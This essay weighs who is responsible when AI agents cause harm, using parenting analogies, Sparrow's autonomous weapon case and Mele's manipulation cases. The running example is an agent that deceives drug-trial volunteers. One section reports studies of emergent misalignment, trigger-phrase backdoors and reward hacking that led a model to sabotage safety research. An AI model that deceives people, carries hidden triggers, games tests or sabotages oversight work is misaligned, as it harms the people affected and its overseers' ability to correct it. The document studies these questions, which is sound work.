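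All of this weakens as the child grows up. Parents lose legal custody when the child turns eighteen, and they can't be blamed for failing to use a power they no longer have. Their influence on the child's character competes with that of teachers, friends and employers, and the child becomes able to examine and reject what they taught. A man who is still cruel at forty has had twenty years to change. His parents will always be the people who created him, but the duty this gave them fades as he becomes able to govern himself.

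An AI system does not grow up in this way after release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps custody, and can have more power over it than parents have over a toddler. The developer can read the agent's logs, change its instructions, retrain it or withdraw it overnight. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can run a copy and the developer loses custody of it, but the developer chose to give up that custody, whether or not the model was ready. A parent who leaves a six-year-old to fend for himself has also lost control of him, and nobody would think this reduced the parent's responsibility for what the boy does next.

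After release, customers can change a model's dispositions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from agents whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. A reckless user helps form the character of the first kind of agent, and this may reduce the developer's share of the responsibility. Parents' share, by contrast, falls mostly because the child takes on responsibility. Fine-tuning changes an agent, but it may not make the agent any better at judging whether the change was for the worse.

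### Answering for someone without being at fault

Parents often answer for things that were not their fault. If a three-year-old scratches a neighbour's car, his mother will normally apologise and offer to pay, even if she was watching him as carefully as anyone could. If she merely explained how careful she had been, the neighbour could fairly feel she had missed the point.

Trystan Goetze, a philosopher of technology, builds on this kind of vicarious responsibility in *Mind the Gap* (2022). He accepts that it is hard to blame any of the designers of an autonomous system for the harm it does, because they are far removed from that harm, work in large teams and cannot fully predict the system's behaviour. But he argues that they are morally entangled with the system, because their role, unlike a bystander's, ties them to what it does. So he thinks they must take responsibility for it, much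 as the mother must for the scratched car.

On this view, even a careful developer would owe the volunteers an explanation and some attempt at repair, which negligence law would not require. It is less clear how much the developer would owe. The parents of a middle-aged murderer may feel entangled with his crime and write to the victims' families, but few people think that they should pay damages. Entanglement seems to justify large costs only when combined with custody or formation. Goetze's argument is also about computing professionals, and most engineers could not come close to affording the volunteers' medical bills, so the argument would have to extend to the company that employs them.

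Sven Nyholm, another ethicist of technology, argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that a machine can be a real agent and still be the junior partner in a human project. He compares the machine to a child who helps an adult rob a bank. The child might do much of the work, but the adult started the robbery and directs it, so the adult is responsible. Nyholm thinks many automated systems act under human supervision in a similar way. A manufacturer that monitors its self-driving cars and keeps updating them is one of the supervisors.

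The example fits a fraudster who uses an AI agent to deceive people, but nobody in the drug trial planned the deceit. A closer parallel would be an adult who tells a child to come back with fifty pounds by evening and doesn't ask how. If the child steals the money, the adult did not order the theft, but he set a target for someone who could not be trusted to see the limits. In the trial, the drug company set the target, and the developer is more like somebody who brought up the child and recommended him for the job.

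### How well developers control an AI's character

The case for holding developers responsible for an AI system's character depends on how far they control it. Developers do try to control it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a long constitution for its model Claude, which describes the character the company aims for in training and names Anthropic as ultimately responsible for the model. The company wants Claude to be so honest that it doesn't tell even white lies. Few parents have described the child they hope to raise in such detail, and parents can't repeat an upbringing if they dislike the result, as a developer can repeat training.

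If a model with a constitution like this sent a volunteer a deceitful letter, the volunteer could use the constitution as evidence that the developer had thought about dishonesty and considered it a fault. It would be weaker evidence that the developer could have prevented the deceit. Anthropic admits in Claude's constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character may not fit the description.

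Jan Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed how imperfect such control can be. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded its answers to eight selected questions and rated about 20% of them misaligned. In some, the model said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

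Flawed code alone did not produce this effect. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment almost disappeared. The model seems to have learned from the apparent malice of the examples as well as their content. In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost none when it was absent. A tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have judged the model safe.

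In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues found the same effect in three families of models, some of them very small. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports, the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

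In these studies the researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, which a sensible developer would avoid. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes an experiment closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents about ways of cheating on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though it went on cheating.

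Whether surprises like these excuse a developer depends partly on when they happened. Turner and colleagues report that experts surveyed before Betley's results were published found them highly unexpected. A developer that had fine-tuned a model on careless code in 2024 could reasonably have said that nobody would have expected it to start praising tyranny. After 2025 that is no longer a good excuse, because developers now know that narrow training can make a model behave badly in general. That knowledge is enough, even though they still can't predict exactly which bad habit will appear. Murray likewise did not require the Crumbleys to foresee how many people their son would shoot.

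Lord Reid's test requires misbehaviour to be very likely, not just possible, and most fine-tuning does not turn a model malicious. But a developer can find out how its model is likely to behave much more easily than a parent can with a child. It can ask the retrained model a few hundred questions on unrelated subjects before anyone uses it. If a fifth of the answers are alarming, further misbehaviour is very likely in Lord Reid's sense. A developer that never asks is careless in a similar way to the Borstal officers who went to bed and left the boys unsupervised.

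Customers who fine-tune a model should run such tests too, because fine-tuning changes its character. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service and runs the resulting model on its own servers may still be responsible, because it still has custody. The excuse is strongest for a developer that tested widely but missed a fault that only an obscure trigger brings out. The volunteers would then have to rely on strict liability or something like Goetze's duty to take responsibility.

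## The autonomous weapon and the argument that nobody is responsible

Goetze thinks developers should take responsibility for some harm that was not their fault. That duty would matter most if autonomous machines often did harm for which nobody was responsible in the ordinary way. The philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known argument that this will happen, and the argument is about a weapon.

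### The surrendered soldiers

In Sparrow's example, an advanced AI system is flying an armed aircraft when it finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. It bombs them, knowing what the bombs will do, with no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. It has reasons for the attack, which might be that guarding the prisoners would take too many resources, that killing them would frighten other soldiers, or that the enemy had destroyed robots it wanted to avenge. None of these reasons justifies the attack, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

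Something a little like this may already have happened. According to Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a United Nations report on Libya mentions a Kargu-2 drone that may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data link to its operator.

Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
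2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a system that makes its own choices may do things they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that does not suffer.
5. Nobody else could be responsible, so armies should not use such weapons.

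The first premise rests on respect for the people who die. Sparrow thinks that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that an army that cannot tell them treats its enemies like vermin. Every war produces some accidents that are nobody's fault, so he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

The third premise needs some defence, because an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery would be fair if autonomous weapons were merely unpredictable. But armies want them because they are supposed to choose targets well, and he thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible for its choice.

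An army could dock the machine's wages, lock it up or destroy it. Sparrow would not count any of this as punishment unless the machine suffered in such a way that people would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever suffer in that way.

### Machines that learn after they leave the maker

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias had already reached a similar conclusion about ordinary products. A traditional machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. This passes control of the machine, and so responsibility for it, from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

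Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the system would learn in that building, and nobody there told it to ignore the executive. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a small child. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume responsibility for them.

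The manufacturer cannot remove the errors without also removing the lifts' ability to adapt, because the lifts learn by trial and error. They have to keep learning because traffic changes, for example when a conference fills one floor for a week and then ends.

The recruiting agent in the drug trial may not keep learning in this way. If its developer finishes training it before release, Matthias's argument applies less directly, since the developer can test the same system that customers will use. The agent's behavior will still depend on the tasks customers give it and what it encounters while doing them.

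### The choice to release the machine

Programmers can be responsible for what a machine does even if they have no control over its individual actions. A man who drives home drunk may be unable to control his car when it hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, people who release a machine they know they cannot control have full control over the decision to release it.

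Matthias almost concedes this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is the main point for anyone seeking compensation. He adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. That could well justify selling lifts that occasionally keep people waiting, but it is a much weaker excuse for selling a weapon that kills prisoners.

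One of Sparrow's two reasons for excusing programmers who were not negligent is that a manufacturer can disclose the weapon's limitations, which shifts responsibility to whoever deploys it. A warning may settle who is responsible as between the manufacturer and the army, but the surrendering soldiers never agreed to it. The warning also proves that the manufacturer knew about the danger. Similarly, the friend in Frowe's Gun case would still be responsible after warning the killer that guns are dangerous.

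His other reason is that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. He describes full autonomy as acting on ends that the agent has in some sense chosen by its own reasoning, which is close to moral agency. But he also thinks that weapons will fall short of this for the foreseeable future. If they have only minimal agency, this reason does not excuse their programmers. The claim that nobody else can be responsible for an autonomous agent's acts is doubtful even for human beings, since Michigan juries convicted the Crumbleys of manslaughter over killings that their son had planned himself.

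Sparrow answers that an agent can be autonomous enough that its makers are not responsible for what it does, and still not be responsible itself. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. The children are too young to be responsible, but their commanders do not fully control them, so he thinks nobody is responsible when they kill civilians. Surely most people would blame a commander more for using children than for using adults, because he gave weapons to people who could not judge how to use them. If so, the comparison also supports holding someone responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

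Sparrow's conclusion also implies that somebody is to blame. If deploying these weapons is wrong, then officers who knowingly deploy them act wrongly, and so do manufacturers who sell them for that purpose. They would be to blame at least for the decision to use the weapon.

Gong (2025) bases a rule for cases in which nobody seems responsible on the idea of an earlier choice. Under this rule, responsibility should go mainly to people who voluntarily used the control they once had in a way that made the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. A developer that sells its agent would normally meet both conditions, and so might the drug company that rents it. But the rule might excuse a laboratory that gave a dangerous model away and expected nothing in return, whereas English law holds a tiger's keeper liable for the harm it does even if the keeper loses money on it.

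### Control over the risk

Neither the programmers nor the officer could control whether this weapon would bomb these soldiers, but they had some control over how likely such an attack was. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that Sparrow himself says the officer accepts the risk when he sends the weapon into action. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the officer is not accountable when things go wrong. Porter cites the philosopher Himmelreich for the view that control over the risk is enough to make the officer open to moral judgement for the harm.

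Matthias argues that statistical predictions do not help determine responsibility, because even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee that the machine makes no errors. But a manufacturer that sold a thousand of these lifts could expect about thirty to do worse, which would help it decide whether they were fit to sell.

But being responsible for a risk is not quite the same as being responsible for a death. Two firms that sell equally dangerous weapons are equally responsible for the risk, even if only one of the weapons ever bombs prisoners. The families of the dead have a special claim on that weapon's maker only if, as McMahan holds and Christie denies, the outcome of a risk affects who is liable.

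### Harm that nobody expected

Responsibility is harder to trace to an earlier choice if nobody had any idea what could go wrong. Porter examines such cases. In one, a care home uses a robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to their preferences. Specialists in elderly care had helped make it safe. A resident called Tom expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard. It wrenches his shoulders and wrists and leaves him in severe pain.

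Porter judges whether anyone controlled what happened using a theory from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which says that someone controls an action if it comes from their own reasoning and responds to their reasons. The manager chose to use the robot and the engineers chose how it would work, so its behaviour came from their decisions. But it did not respond to their reasons, because none of them would have treated the noise of a lawnmower as a reason to pull harder. Someone nearby might have been able to stop the robot, but Porter warns that this kind of control means little without time to use it.

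Porter therefore accepts that people sometimes lack the control and knowledge that responsibility normally requires. This is probably the best argument for a responsibility gap, since a drunk driver can foresee a crash, but nobody at the care home foresaw what happened.

Yet Porter herself rejects the gap. She argues that the manager and the engineers delegated a task to the robot, so responsibility for what it did traces back to them even though they had lost control by then. The harm is attributable to them, so it is fair to judge them morally for it. They are also blameworthy if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. Helping frail people to stand and sparing staff exhausting work seem good enough purposes, so perhaps nobody is to blame for Tom's injuries. A weapon that might kill prisoners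 would need a far better justification.

The injury may also have been more foreseeable than it seems. Although nobody could have predicted the lawnmower's role, it was predictable that a machine strong enough to lift an adult might sometimes pull too hard. The law on broken chains of causation often requires no more foresight than this, as in *Corr*. A harm that nobody could have foreseen even in general terms would be a better example of a responsibility gap, but such harms are probably much rarer.

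### Many small contributions

There might also be nobody to blame for what an AI system does because so many people worked on it. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a true gap, in which nobody is responsible, from cases where it is merely hard to tell who is. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was poorly designed. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible.

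The ferry is a fairly easy case because several people had plainly not done their jobs. Suppose instead that fifty engineers work on a weapon. One team makes it take account of the cost of guarding prisoners. Another lets it change its plans when costs rise. Neither decision is careless on its own and nobody knows about both, but together they lead the weapon to bomb the soldiers. If every engineer has a good excuse, none of them is to blame, however many there are.

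Usually, though, someone has the job of making sure the teams share what they know. If no one did, the managers should have assigned it. Blame does seem out of place in the rarer case where the company was well run and its careful staff still missed the problem.

Even when someone is to blame, their fault may seem much too small for what happened. The Crumbleys were guilty of manslaughter, but their son was guilty of murder. If the weapon deliberately massacred prisoners, the managers of the weapons company might be guilty of carelessness, but nobody would be guilty of murder. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice does not close this part of the gap, because no human ever chose to kill the prisoners.

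### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people, not a gap in responsibility. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents are entitled to ask the driver to account for the death. The driver might answer only that he did his best and failed.

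Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Someone is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. His argument builds on John Gardner's claim that a reason does not disappear when somebody fails to satisfy it. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today but didn't take them has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe. Since he can no longer do that, he should do the next best thing, which Kiener thinks includes answering to the family.

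In one of Kiener's AI cases, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. The software sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Both the software and the tyres were necessary for the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, along with any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. A small contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer but does not remove it.

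The duty to guard against harm limits this list. The firm that supplied Carol's office with electricity also contributed to the crash, but it had no duty to look for faults in her software. Kiener therefore has a better way than Frowe to exclude remote contributors, although he assumes that everyone involved in developing and using an AI system has some such duty.

Kiener admits that having so many responsible people is a problem. Holding all of them to account is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can help by taking responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them to account. Before release, a developer could take responsibility on behalf of everyone who worked on its agent.

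Kiener's view meets part of Sparrow's concern about the relatives of the dead. The engineers could tell them how the weapon worked and why they had thought it safe. They could not give a reason for bombing the prisoners, because they never had one. Being answerable does not make the engineers guilty of anything. Kiener leaves blame open until an inquiry finds fault, and he challenges those who defend the idea of a responsibility gap to explain why anyone would need more blame than that. The challenge is fair for car crashes, but Sparrow can reply that for war crimes, the consequences for how armies fight will be disastrous if courts have nobody to prosecute.

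### Who pays when nobody is to blame

Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. He infers that it would be unjust to hold manufacturers liable if they cannot predict what their machines will do. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two, and also distinguishes being the author of an event from being open to moral sanction for it. On this view, someone may be legally liable for a harm even if nobody is morally to blame.

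McMahan thinks the careful driver in his example is liable to defensive harm even though he is not to blame. A careful developer that knows its agent will sometimes behave in unexpected ways is in much the same position. On the rival view, only blameworthy people are liable to defensive harm, so a gap in blame would also be a gap in this kind of liability. The surrendering soldiers could then still shoot down the aircraft, but they could not claim that a blameless engineer had lost the right not to be harmed.

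If an AI agent caused harm that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the victims would bear the loss under negligence law, and the developer would bear it under strict liability. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance, but this doesn't explain why the public should pay for a risk that a company chose to take. Kiener's view also leaves open who should pay, because the lorry driver in his example can avoid liability by showing that he took proper care. The volunteers in the drug trial could therefore demand an explanation from a careful developer but might not get any money.

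Kiener's worry about singling people out is less serious for compensation than for blame. The law can let the volunteers recover their whole loss from one company, which can then claim a share from the others, but it can't fairly imprison one engineer as a representative of fifty. Any gap in blame is therefore mainly a problem for criminal trials, and it gives the developer little reason to refuse to pay the volunteers' medical bills.

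## An artificial agent that could itself be blamed

Nobody can sensibly blame Sparrow's aircraft for bombing the prisoners. But if the recruiting agent in the drug trial had full moral agency, it would have understood that deceiving the volunteers was wrong, and it could instead have reported that it would miss its target. The volunteers would have a wrongdoer to blame, and the developer's defence would be at its strongest. The judges in *Kennedy* held that a heroin supplier did not cause a death because an informed adult had made his own decision, and the agent would be making its own decisions in much the same sense.

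That defence assumes that if the agent is responsible, its maker is not. A well-known case in the philosophy of free will lets us consider separately whether the agent is responsible and whether its maker is.

### Diana and Ernie

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe a case that Alfred Mele published in 2006. Diana is a goddess who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its past and its laws allow only one future, and she knows enough about both to predict what a zygote will grow up to do. She creates one in a woman called Mary, and it becomes Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man. Thirty years later, he deliberates and does what Diana wanted. Mele doesn't specify the act, so suppose that Ernie murders a neighbour.

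Philosophers mostly use the case to ask whether Ernie is responsible for the act. One argument is that he is not, and that because he does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic universe, nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Some philosophers reply that Ernie is responsible, however odd his origins. Harry Frankfurt's view commits him to this, since he thinks responsibility depends only on what goes on in a person's head around the time of the act.

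Others look for a difference between Ernie and the rest of us. In another of Mele's cases, psychologists replace the values of a kind woman called Sally with those of a killer while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, finds that this fits her new values, and kills him. Perhaps Sally is not responsible because the psychologists bypassed her capacities for judging and changing her values. But that would not excuse Ernie, because Diana did all her work before he had any capacities to bypass. An AI system that a developer trains from scratch is in Ernie's position. If the developer trained an honest agent and later overwrote its honesty, the agent would be more like Sally.

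Diana is much easier to judge. She wanted the neighbour dead and arranged it. If Ernie is not responsible, she used him as a tool, and if he is, she resembles someone who hires a killer, except that a hired killer might refuse. Either way she is to blame for the murder, so judging her does not require settling the dispute about Ernie.

*Zygote Argument Remixed* replaces the goddess Diana with two ordinary parents, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie with the same specific intentions. It argues that their intentions are irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for what he does as an adult. That is plausible, but their intentions could still matter a great deal to their own responsibility. Real parents could not expect such a plan to work, though if they somehow knew it would, they would be as guilty as Diana.

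### What Diana intends and what she foresees

Now suppose Diana has nothing against the neighbour. She creates Ernie because he will write a great symphony at twenty-five, and she knows that he will also commit the murder at thirty. Intending a death may be worse than foreseeing one, but she has still knowingly brought about the death of someone who never agreed to it. She could have created a different composer or nobody. Her only real defence would be that Ernie does enough good to justify the killing, for example by saving a thousand lives. Even then, the neighbour's death would be the lesser evil, and his family could claim compensation.

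Christian theologians have long faced a similar problem, because they believe that God created people while foreseeing their sins. In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas compared sin to a limp. The power to move causes the leg to move, but the leg's crookedness causes the limp. Similarly, he argued, God gives people the power to act, but the fault in a sinful act comes from their own wills. This argument would not help a developer much, because the developer also made the part of the system that the fault comes from.

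Aquinas also wrote that a pilot who is not steering causes a shipwreck only if he was able and obliged to steer. He thought God had no obligation to prevent every sin. A developer that can correct or withdraw its agent is like a pilot who is able to steer, and it is hard to see why it would not also be obliged to. In the sixteenth century, the Jesuit Luis de Molina argued that God knows what every possible person would freely do in every situation. On his view, Ernie's creator could have foreseen the murder even if Ernie committed it freely. Followers of Molina usually add that God permits sins for the sake of a greater good, but a company has neither God's knowledge of what is good overall nor his authority to decide who should suffer for it.

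No developer has Diana's foresight either. Suppose she knows only that Ernie has a 1% chance of becoming a murderer. Parents also know that their child might kill someone, and nobody holds them responsible merely for having the child. But they cannot examine several embryos and choose the one least likely to kill. If Diana could easily have done that and did not bother, she risked someone else's life for no good reason.

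Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, proposes that an activity is foreseeably risky if people may engage in it only while observing certain duties of care. Driving is an obvious example. Conceiving a child probably does not meet this definition, although raising one may. Releasing an AI agent surely does, because a developer that released one without any testing would be acting wrongly. This helps explain why a 1% risk counts more heavily against a developer than against a parent.

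Copying an agent changes the nature of the risk, because copies of an AI system tend to make the same choice in the same circumstances, whereas different people would each make their own. A hundred copies might therefore do no harm for years and then all do the same harm in one week.

A harm can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely. Rivers (2026), in *Robots from Venus, Robots from Mars*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, imagines a magic show with a machine that will shoot someone if a random number generator lands on one number out of about a billion. It works safely in rehearsal, but on stage the number comes up. Rivers thinks the people who made, sold and used the machine must answer for the death, although it was extremely unlikely. The example is persuasive partly because these people all knew the machine had a gun in it. It does not follow that a developer can foresee every harm someone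 could imagine.

In the last version, Diana makes every reasonable check, finds nothing wrong and could not have known that Ernie would kill, so she is no more responsible than an ordinary murderer's mother. Rivers similarly distinguishes between two researchers whose published code ends up in a weapon that kills civilians. One had worked on hunter-killer drones and could have expected her code to contribute to something like this. The other was trying to automate cancer research, and Rivers is less inclined to ask her to answer for the deaths.

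Ernie can think the same thoughts and commit the same murder in all these versions, yet Diana's responsibility ranges from that of a murderer to almost nothing. His moral agency therefore cannot determine Diana's responsibility. This fits Frowe's view that a later agent's choice matters to an earlier person's responsibility only through what the earlier person could foresee.

An agent's moral agency could still reduce its creator's blame indirectly. If an agent understood why lying was wrong and had told the truth under pressure for years, its developer would have some reason to rely on it, as people rely on each other. If the agent then lied to a volunteer, the lie would be harder to foresee than if the agent had never understood why lying was wrong. A developer that had watched its agent lie in thirty tests would not have this excuse, however well the agent understood morality.

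### Whether a designed agent can be to blame

Some philosophers would say that no artificial agent could be to blame in Ernie's position. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, starts from the fact that people already blame companies. A chemical company can represent the world, weigh the cost of treating its waste against the harm of dumping it in a river, and choose. A machine can apparently do the same. Companies are not conscious and feel no pain, but people still boycott and punish them, so Courtenage does not think a lack of feeling excuses machines.

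Courtenage thinks machines are permanently excused from blame because their designers fixed the beliefs and desires from which they choose. Suppose that X secretly blocks every action of Y's that would not hurt Z. Y can still be responsible for hurting Z if Y wanted to do that anyway. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y can consider only hurting Z, the choice is not Y's own. Courtenage thinks designing a machine resembles this second kind of interference. Companies do not have this excuse because they consist of human beings, who can revise a company's aims according to values that its founders never gave them.

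Courtenage considers whether a machine could escape its designers' influence by acting at random or rewriting its own code. Randomness does not help, because the designers chose to include it. Rewriting does not help either, because the machine would judge each change by standards that came from its original design.

But human beings are in a similar position. Nobody chooses their genes or early upbringing, and someone who reconsiders the values her parents taught her has to use standards she also got from somewhere. According to Mickelson, Ernie's problem is that he did not create himself, which is a separate issue from determinism. If not having created himself is enough to excuse Ernie, the same reason excuses every human being.

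One could answer that designers, unlike genes, have aims. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys views on which being subject to another agent's will reduces a person's responsibility, and describes several difficulties with them. The case of Natalie, from De Marco and Cyr's survey, suggests one. She is as kind as Sally was until a freak electromagnetic storm gives her a killer's values overnight, as a team of psychologists did to Sally. If Sally is not responsible for what she does next, it is hard to believe that Natalie is.

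A better reply, from Courtenage, is that influence comes in degrees. Teachers and parents shape people without controlling them completely, and a machine with a sufficiently general design might also be free enough to be responsible. Courtenage's example is a robot told only to make people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn how from the people around it. Courtenage does not say where the threshold lies.

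Behavior that arises by accident in training is poor evidence that an AI system is free, because a system can behave in ways its developers never specified without being able to reflect on that behavior. Developers today leave a great deal unspecified, often without meaning to. In the emergent misalignment experiments, for example, models praised tyranny although nobody had told them to.

Courtenage leaves open who is responsible if the machine is not. Excusing the recruiting agent does not show that its developer is to blame. A hypnotist who makes someone commit a theft is responsible for it, but he wanted the theft, whereas the developer did not want anyone deceived. The developer might have been careless, or might be as innocent as Diana in the last version.

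### A manipulated attacker

Philosophers of defensive harm have also asked how manipulation affects the liability of the person manipulated. In Massimo Renzo's main case, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has to kill Clint. In a second version, an optical illusion caused by odd lighting misleads her in the same way. In a third, Al sincerely believes what he tells her.

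Renzo holds that Bianca is equally responsible in all three versions, though many people would say she is less responsible when Al is lying. She weighs the evidence equally well in each version, and from her point of view Al the liar is indistinguishable from Al the honest informant. But Renzo argues that she is not equally liable. When Al lies, his liability pre-empts hers, so he should bear at least some of the burden in her place.

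Renzo sets three conditions for making a manipulator bear the cost. The manipulated person must act on apparent reasons that differ from her real ones, and the manipulator must have produced that difference intentionally and acted culpably or recklessly. Making him bear the cost must also serve the purpose that justifies imposing it. Suppose Al manipulates Bianca into attacking Clint. If Clint could save himself by harming either of them, he should harm Al, but the principle does not direct the harm to Al if harming him would not stop Bianca.

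Renzo's reason is that Al has wronged not only Clint but also Bianca, whose own powers of reasoning he used to make her break a serious duty. Al therefore wrongs someone who comes after him in the causal chain, whereas the vandal in Bazargan-Forward's bulldozer case wrongs the employee who came before her.

The principle would apply quite directly to a manager at the drug company who gave a morally capable agent forged reports that the side effect did not exist. The agent would mislead the volunteers in good faith, and the manager should pay for their treatment before anyone asked the agent to bear a cost. The principle is less useful against a developer, because Renzo confines his argument to deception and sets aside cases in which the manipulator changes someone's values, such as brainwashing child soldiers. Training is closer to those cases. The principle also requires the manipulation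 to be intentional, so it would not cover a developer that gave its agent bad values by accident.

### Does the agent's share come out of the creator's?

A developer might argue that if its agent deserves most of the blame, little can be left for anybody else, but this wrongly treats responsibility as a fixed quantity. Suppose that responsibility for the neighbour's murder totals 100 points, with 60 for Diana and 40 for Ernie. Mele suggests a version of the story in which Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible for anything. Her 60 points would then have to go to Ernie. It is absurd that Diana's madness before he was born would make him far more blameworthy when his own conduct is the same.

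Courts do not treat responsibility as a fixed quantity either. For example, both the Crumbleys and their son were convicted. In such cases, people may be responsible for different things. De Marco and Cyr report Michael McKenna's view that someone in Sally's position is as responsible for her later acts as anyone else would be, but is not responsible for the character that produced them. If the same is true of artificial agents, the recruiting agent would be responsible for its lies, and the developer would be responsible for making an agent disposed to lie.

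Some cases seem to support dividing responsibility, but a person can also seem less responsible when no one else takes on a share. Rivers discusses a version of Kaiserman's bomb case in which the fuse goes out and a passing arsonist relights it. The man who first lit it seems less responsible for the death, as though the arsonist had taken over part of his share. But he also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse. Lightning cannot be responsible for anything, so the responsibility he loses goes to no one and the total shrinks.

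Rivers cites Michael Zimmerman's explanation that intervening agents matter only because their acts are hard to foresee and control. Kaiserman prefers to say that the man contributed less to the death. Neither explanation reduces a developer's responsibility merely because its agent is a moral agent. The developer would have to show that the agent's conduct was hard to foresee, or that its own contribution was small.

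The cost of the volunteers' treatment is a fixed sum, so whatever one party pays, the others do not have to. Some defensive harms also cannot be divided, and under McMahan's rule for those cases it would matter who is more responsible. A morally capable agent that lied deliberately could well be more responsible than a careful developer. If shutting down either the agent or the developer's whole business would stop the letters, it would then be fair to shut down the agent instead of the business, but the medical bills would still have to be paid.

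### Legal personhood

One response is to let an AI system owe duties and incur debts in its own name. Companies already do this, although they are not people in the ordinary sense. Many writers worry that developers and their customers would use such a system to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue a program that has no money.

Rivers reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons. In the thesis's main example, a weapon that has passed its tests unexpectedly attacks civilians, and nobody has been careless. Under vicarious liability, an army is normally liable for wrongs that its soldiers commit in the course of their work. But a weapon has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the army might be liable. Rivers would therefore make the weapon a legal person with a duty not to attack civilians. If the weapon broke that duty, the army would have to pay, even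 if every officer had taken proper care.

This would extend what English courts already do. The Supreme Court has held the prison service liable for the negligence of a prisoner who worked in its kitchen. It has also held a council liable for abuse by foster parents whom the council could not closely supervise. In both cases the organisation created a risk by assigning its own work to somebody else. Rivers thinks an army does the same when it sends out an autonomous weapon.

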